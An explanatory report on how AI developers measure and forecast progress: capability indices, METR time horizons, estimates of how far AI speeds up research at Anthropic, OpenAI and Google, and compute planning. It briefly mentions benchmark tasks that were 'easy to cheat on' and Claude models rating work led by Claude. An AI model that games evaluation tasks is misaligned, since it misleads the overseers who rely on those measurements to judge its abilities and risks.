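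A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Which company seems to lead therefore depends partly on which benchmarks are included and how they are divided, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Almost every model is still near the bottom of the curve on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so their difficulty is mostly guesswork, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

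### Is progress speeding up?

Developers use indices like this both to forecast and to look for acceleration. If AI systems were doing a large share of the development of their successors, each generation should arrive sooner or improve by more, and the trend line should get steeper.

Google DeepMind maintains a General Capability Index. According to secondary accounts, it covers 123 models and 92 benchmarks and has risen by about 0.1 points a month. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the index rose steadily until Gemini 4 Argon scored above its trend line. Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, though the lab's chief gave AI more of the credit in an interview published in late November. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research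 and development, and that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

A single model above the trend line is weak evidence about whether the trend has steepened. It could reflect noise, a one-time jump, or the start of a steeper trend, and developers can tell which only from later models.

Anthropic has more data points and uses its own version of Epoch AI's index. To estimate how much progress has sped up, it fits one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, then divides the recent slope by the earlier one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how this estimate grew. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) The system card for a Claude Haiku model put recent progress at about 1.7 times the earlier pace. Including more of Anthropic's unreleased models raised the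 figure to about 1.9. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Anyone can do a rough version of this calculation with Epoch AI's public scores. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 22.4 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. But if the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7 and was released only twelve days before Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.3.

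More than half of the apparent acceleration in the public data depends on one model. Mowshowitz makes a similar point: someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability took one step up with the Mythos models and that the rate of progress didn't otherwise change. These lead to very different forecasts, because a step happens once, while a steeper slope adds more every year. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single step, but people outside Anthropic can't easily check this.

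Even a confirmed change of slope wouldn't show what caused it. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic, while Google credits compute and investment for Argon's score. Ho and colleagues give a way to see what each explanation would require. They split a model's ability into a part that comes from training compute and a part that comes from better algorithms:

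C = k ln F + b

F is the training compute, k is the ability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The central estimates are 0.168 for k and a rise in b of about 0.30 a year. Algorithms account for 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year, and the remaining 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

Training compute would have to grow more than 100-fold a year to double the slope to 1.10 by itself, and nobody is increasing it that fast. Algorithms alone could double the slope if b rose 2.8 times as fast as before. Better algorithms are therefore the likelier main cause of a doubling, but this doesn't show that AI found them. Extra staff and extra compute for experiments would also help find them, which is one reason Google's explanation is hard to separate from METR's. The numbers are rough. Ho and colleagues took k from three families of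 Meta's Llama models, and depending on the family, algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

METR had better evidence than an index. Its list of what Anthropic provided, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute and forecasts of a future model's results. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The public argument therefore relies more on the slopes than METR's own judgment did.

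### METR's time horizon

An index score of 162 means little to anyone who hasn't used models with similar scores. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR estimates a model's horizon in four steps.

1. Skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. For tasks without such timings it estimates the time.
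2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's horizon.

The curve is the same one that Epoch AI uses, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β ln(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. If β is 1 and the horizon is 8 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably do a day's work. The 8 hours are the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

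METR finds the trend by plotting the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling of the horizon takes up the same space. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR measures only public models and, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, sometimes measures them late or skips them.

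In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months, and put the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. They added new, harder tasks because the strongest models could already do most of the old ones.

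### One year after 27 hours

If a horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, which is about 10 when T = 3.6 and about 3.3 when T = 7. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so small differences in the estimated doubling time soon lead to large differences in the forecast. METR has published several estimates, using different tasks and starting dates. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, these estimates imply the following.

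| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 89 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 186 hours |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 272 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 463 hours |

The seven-month trend leads to tasks that take a little over two 40-hour working weeks, and the November trend leads to tasks that take almost seven. After two years, the tasks take about seven weeks on the seven-month trend and well over a year on the November trend.

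Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent progress had perhaps been faster, so Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. The forecast looks quite good again given November's figure of up to 27 hours, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so that figure and the forecast may not be on quite the same scale.

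### How much the tasks matter

Changing the test tasks can change the measured trend even when the models stay the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and removed or revised some tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set an improvement but says its mix of task difficulty is probably slightly different.

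Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

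By METR's estimates, the leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 (March 2023, about 3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, about an hour). Doubling times fitted to data starting in 2023 or 2024 include that stretch, so they may overstate the pace of underlying progress. Fithian found the relation close to linear above 30 minutes, which is reassuring for comparisons among recent models.

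Measurement gets harder as the horizon grows. METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and such tasks take people days, so timing them is slow and expensive. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had human timings for only five. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top, so no one could tell from this measurement whether progress over a year had been slow or fast.

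The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too high or all too low, but multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the slope of the trend line. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and therefore the doubling time. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary expert. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for that.

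### Straight lines and curves

The same progress can look steady or explosive, depending on the scale. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's horizons and found a close fit (R² = 0.85) with the formula

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where h is the horizon in minutes. GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, comes out at about three hours. METR's two estimates for it were 138 and 214 minutes. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on the index becomes a horizon that grows 7.6 times a year. Both descriptions fit the same models, and neither scale is the natural one. A forecaster who calls progress linear and one who calls it exponential may not disagree about anything.

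The conversion to hours also magnifies errors. The confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units, so the increase over three years would be between 1.35 and 2.01 units. That range looks modest on the index, but it corresponds to a horizon between about 150 and about 1,700 times as long as today's.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures produced this way no longer reflect real work. Naam converted index scores into horizons and compared them with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give their own AI systems. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and the gap was growing.

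Part of the gap probably comes from the conversion. Naam's method gives the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the converted figure was too high even for METR's own tasks. But this error seems unlikely to account for the full factor of 33, and OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. A forecast may be right about benchmark horizons and still be far too optimistic about what a developer can delegate.

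### Breaks in the trend

Extending a trend line gives accurate forecasts until the pace of progress changes, and forecasters usually recognise a change only afterwards. Ho and colleagues tested what their method would have predicted in early September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. With later data, they could date the change to April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69.

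The date and size of a break in the trend depend on the measure, even in hindsight. Epoch AI finds a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. It links both roughly to the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, but April was months before the first reasoning model became public.

Ho and colleagues simulated a break in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If progress sped up in one period out of five and the method always caught it, 100 periods would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and the same caution applies to slope ratios like Anthropic's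 when they are based on a few recent models.

A trend line also doesn't show what causes the trend. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, estimates from Ho and colleagues imply that the yearly gain would fall from 0.55 units to about 0.3. If AI took over more of the research, the gain could rise. A forecaster who expects either change has to adjust the projection by hand, as Cotra did for the recent speed-up.

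Some abilities have no trend to extend yet. Both kinds of scale depend on tasks with answers that a computer or a marking scheme can check, and reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task. For its November update, METR also tested models on work that needs judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a rate of improvement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

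## How do developers measure how much AI speeds up their own research?

A trend line gives a good forecast only if the drivers of past progress continue at the same rate. AI systems now do part of the research that improves later AI systems, so the rate may rise. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best AI models gain about 0.55 units of ability a year, 0.30 of them from better algorithms. If AI doubled the speed at which algorithms improve, the yearly gain would be 0.85 units. Over two years, the old trend would predict a gain of 1.10 units, but the true gain would be 1.70. If those better models sped up research further, the forecast would fall further behind each year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in months.

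Recent trends already include some help from AI, so a forecaster who takes last year's pace and adds a further speedup for AI counts part of that help twice. To avoid this, the forecaster needs to know how large AI's effect is today and how fast it is growing. Developers can't observe either directly, because nobody can rerun the past year at the same company without AI. Instead, they measure code, running time, spending, finished tasks and the opinions of their staff.

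### Anthropic's code figures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which The Decoder used in its headline about the report. Their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic's records can trace to Claude. People wrote less than a fifth of the merged code, because those records have gaps and the untraced lines include automatically generated files.

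Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that when AI writes 90% of the code, productivity rises less than twofold, because AI lets people produce large amounts of code of very little value with little effort. That is well below the tenfold gain one might infer from people writing only one line in ten. The share also doesn't measure how much code is produced. If engineers produced the same code as before but Claude typed 90% of it, and they spent the time they saved checking it, research would go no faster.

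One of Anthropic's measures is the amount of code each engineer merges per day. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In its October share prospectus, the company reported that the measure had exceeded 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter, and that Claude made over 90% of September's code contributions. Anthropic's researchers surely didn't become more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next. Either Anthropic counted code differently for the two figures, or much of the added code is worth little.

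AI does some work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to these errors for four years, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of labour.

### Asking the staff

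In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. The question's wording usefully excludes extra projects like the 800 fixes. But employees have never done this year's work without AI, so they had to imagine how much they would have produced.

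People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, describes a 2025 METR study of open-source programmers who thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, but doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic still expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR (2026) had already objected to the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

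### Testing Claude on research work

Anthropic also gives its models research tasks. With each release, it asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about 3 times on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold result alone. Anthropic warns against reading that result as a speed-up of real training.

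Another test was closer to complete research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

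A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test because there is no answer key. Anthropic searched researchers' working sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when the researcher had taken a detour, and found 129. It showed each Claude model the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

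The 64% covers only moments when the researchers chose badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly in one decision out of ten, a model with these two success rates would beat them on about 24% of all decisions. Such a model would still be useful to a researcher who can recognise the better idea, but it wouldn't be reliable enough to choose the next move on its own.

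### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led. People still supervised the work counted as "led", so the 26% isn't the share of research that Claude did unsupervised.

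Claude could have been writing most of Anthropic's code in February while leading under 1% of the work, since Kwa thinks that AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025. The share of work Claude leads is therefore more informative about research automation than the share of code it writes. It is also easier to get wrong, because deciding who led a project takes more judgment than counting lines, and here a Claude model is judging work done by Claude. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like this one.

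### Agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, including subagents, which are agents that other agents start. A researcher who runs five agents for five hours reaches about that total. The figure measures how much OpenAI uses agents rather than how much they achieve, because it includes time spent on failed attempts and would fall by half if the agents did the same work twice as fast.

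Spending has the same weakness. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In a November follow-up, it reported that the median had reached $2,400 by October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. The median rose fourfold in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

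Research can't be speeding up as fast as researchers' AI output is growing. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 13-fold for employees in legal roles, who presumably didn't do 13 times as much legal work.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Requests for help in one of the main internal support channels had fallen. Several teams saw fewer researchers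 come to their help sessions, and one stopped holding them to concentrate on other improvements. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the increase can't be attributed to agents alone because OpenAI's supply of computing had also grown a lot.

Success rates are closer to what a forecaster wants to know. For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether an agent had done what a researcher asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. It left out cases where the outcome was unclear. The November post narrows the question to tasks that agents finished without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

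- On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.
- On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

In the first half of the year, people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success count for those tasks by more than half.

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. All these rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. They overstate what agents could do across all research if researchers avoid giving agents work that they expect to go wrong, and they understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder work.

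### Google's more cautious conclusion

AI also writes most of Google's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's account of the company's October report on Gemini 4 Argon. Both can be true because a person can direct a change without typing any of it. Both also fit Google's conclusion that AI had not significantly sped up its research from end to end.

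Google and Anthropic both report that AI writes most of their code, but they disagree about whether it has sped up progress much. The companies may differ in how well they use AI, or in how they define acceleration. Either way, an outsider couldn't tell from the share of AI-written code alone which company was speeding up.

### Why the figures can't be compared

The table puts the companies' main figures together.

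| Developer | What it measured | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | Code records |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Code records |
| Anthropic | Research staff's output, compared with having no AI | 4 times (March 2026) | Staff estimates |
| Anthropic | Claude's next step better than the researcher's, after a detour | 64% (April 2026) | Ratings by Claude |
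| Anthropic | Research and development work led by Claude | 26% (August 2026) | Ratings by Anthropic's models |
| OpenAI | Agent running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays (August 2026) | Usage records |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's use of AI, at list prices | $2,400 a day (October 2026) | Usage records |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 46% (October 2026) | OpenAI's estimate |
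| Google DeepMind | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | 88% (October 2026 report) | Google's figure |

OpenAI's 46% is of tasks that researchers gave to agents, Anthropic's 26% is of all its AI research and development, and Google's 12% is of code changes, so the figures can't be compared directly as shares of research done by AI. For example, an agent that completes a three-hour task alone adds to OpenAI's figure even if a person designed the larger project. The same task might add nothing to Anthropic's figure, because Claude didn't lead the project.

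Success rates that sound alike can measure different things. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI reported a 35% success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures can't be used to tell which company's agents are better, because Anthropic sorted tasks by open-endedness and OpenAI by length, and an open-ended task can be short. Each company also used its own judge.

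The figures are more useful for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies, provided that the company keeps the same definition. Even then, a change in the work can look like a change in the AI's ability. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

### Amdahl's law

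The main reason why none of these figures gives the speed-up of research is that AI helps with some parts of the work much more than others. Computer scientists call the resulting limit Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the overall speed-up.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 6 hours and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 hours and is about 2.2 times faster overall. Someone who measured only the automated part would report a tenfold speed-up. Making that part instantaneous would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.5. Doubling the speed of the remaining work instead would cut the project to 26 hours, a speed-up of about 3.8.

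As the rest of the work gets faster, the slow part also takes up more of people's time, rising from 40% of the work to 87%. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code, and staff now have far more project ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

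Forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the same formula. While 40% of the work remains manual, progress can be at most 2.5 times as fast. But automating half of that work would raise the limit to 5, and automating half of the rest would raise it to 10. Small improvements in judgment, the ability that Anthropic tried to measure with its 129 detours, could then matter more than any further increase in code.

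### From code to research output

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each unit of research always needed the same amount of code, even instant coding could only double their output, and they would write twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much, so they must be using more code for each unit of other work than before.

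Kwa tried to work out what that implies for research. The simplest version of the model uses a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

M is the increase in code output, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in their research output. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is about 2.8. Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other kinds of research work, and U stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 in the more plausible cases. If code can't replace other work well, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much, which frees time for other work. If code replaces other work easily, they have probably moved more of their time into coding, where AI makes them only about four or five times as fast.

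The eightfold increase itself is a shakier input than the formula. Kwa lists several reasons why it might overstate useful code:

- AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 study, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, the gain in research output falls to about 2.
- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. In that case the gain is between 2.3 and 2.7, before any correction for length.
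- Researchers may write code that contributes little to their research because doing so has become easy or fun.

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, for coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Putting the prospectus's figure of 45 into the same formula gives 6.7, which is hard to believe only one quarter later. The formula assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time, which becomes less plausible as code becomes easier to produce.

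### From research output to progress

When researchers produce 2.5 times as much, models improve less than 2.5 times as fast, because the researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed-up of progress equals the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays fixed, a labour speed-up of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes a labour speed-up of about 3.5.

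By that formula, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey would make progress about 2.1 times as fast. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic judged that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling, and estimated that a doubling would need a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or around fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the staff were really four times as productive, and guesses that a labour speed-up of about fivefold would be enough to double the pace. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up needed is about eight times Redwood's, a difference that matters a great deal for forecasts.

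METR started instead with the models' results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

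METR then guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be working at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is close to the 1.8 that follows from Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas. It also fits Anthropic's public statement in August that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold, as reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). This agreement gives the estimate only limited support, because the 80% and the exponents are guesses, and modest changes to any of them would move the answer above 2 or well below 1.5.

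When Anthropic assesses the risks of automated research, one threshold is whether AI has doubled the company's pace of research, so small errors in measuring the speedup matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

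## How do developers forecast how much compute they will need?

Developers have to order chips long before they use them, because building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. A developer that orders too little turns customers away and slows its own research, and one that orders too much may go bankrupt. In April 2026 Anthropic had too little compute, and its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

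In a 2026 podcast interview, Invest Like the Best's *Anthropic's CFO on Compute, Scaling to $30B ARR*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, explained how the company plans its compute purchases. Rao spends 30% to 40% of working time on compute, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*.

### From expected use to gigawatts

Anthropic starts by modelling customer demand from the bottom up, then adds the compute it needs to keep its models among the best. It hasn't published its forecasting model, but outside estimates are enough to build a rough version.

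1. **Customer use.** Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 billion a year by the time a new data centre opens. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million a year for each megawatt that serves customers. The source is an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (the two are not related). At that rate, the developer needs 2 gigawatts to serve its customers.
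2. **Training and experiments.** Dylan Patel estimates that the leading labs have used about 40% of their compute to serve customers, 50% for research and 10% to develop the models themselves. At those shares, 2 gigawatts for customers implies 5 gigawatts in total. A gigawatt costs about $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the bill is $50 billion to $75 billion.
3. **Efficiency.** Rao reports that each new version of Claude Opus has processed tokens more efficiently than the last, sometimes several times more. If efficiency doubles, the same customers need only 1 gigawatt. Reinforcement learning gets cheaper too, because most of its compute goes into having the model attempt tasks. But lower costs also attract more use, and total spending has kept rising.
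4. **Delivery.** The developer then compares its needs with the dates on which chips and power will arrive. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction and when it would have power, as well as how much the company had contracted. If demand grows 10% a month and a site opens six months late, demand will by then be 1.8 times what it was on the planned opening date.

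The next big training run is the easiest item to forecast, but it is a small part of total compute. Dylan Patel estimates that pretraining Mythos drew less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when Anthropic had gigawatts of capacity. Most research compute goes to experiments with new architectures, data and settings, and scaling laws can't predict how many of those experiments researchers will want to run in two years.

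Anthropic's staff also use a lot of compute. Rao estimates that the company could earn billions of dollars by using their share to serve customers instead, but it keeps that compute for staff because its current models help build the next ones.

Less is known about how OpenAI divides its compute. The split of 50%, 10% and 40% is an outsider's estimate for the leading labs, and Dylan Patel thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been moving towards research. Anthropic's accounts suggest an even higher research share. By Kahn's figures, research took about 80% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or 75% if the research figure also includes the cost of serving customers. The 75% share fits better with the $5.6 billion that Forlini reports for all compute in the second quarter, because the 80% share would mean that compute spending fell from the first quarter.

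### The cone of uncertainty

Rao calls the range of possible outcomes a "cone of uncertainty" because it widens the further ahead the company looks. Small differences in monthly growth compound into very large differences in demand.

| Months ahead | Demand at 10% a month | Demand at 15% a month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times today's | 1.5 times | 1.1 |
| 12 | 3.1 times | 5.4 times | 1.7 |
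| 24 | 9.8 times | 28.6 times | 2.9 |

A developer that uses 1 gigawatt today would need almost 10 gigawatts in two years in the slower-growth case and almost 29 in the faster one. Early data would barely distinguish the two cases, because they differ by only 14% after three months. Better efficiency would lower both figures but leave the ratio between them unchanged. If each unit of use took a quarter of the compute after two years, the developer would need 2.5 gigawatts in one case and 7.2 in the other, which is still a 2.9-fold difference.

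Real growth rates have varied far more than this. Rao said that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly 50% a month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue was 45% higher in the third quarter than in the second, or about 13% a month. Anyone who had projected the first quarter's growth forward even six months would have ordered far too much compute.

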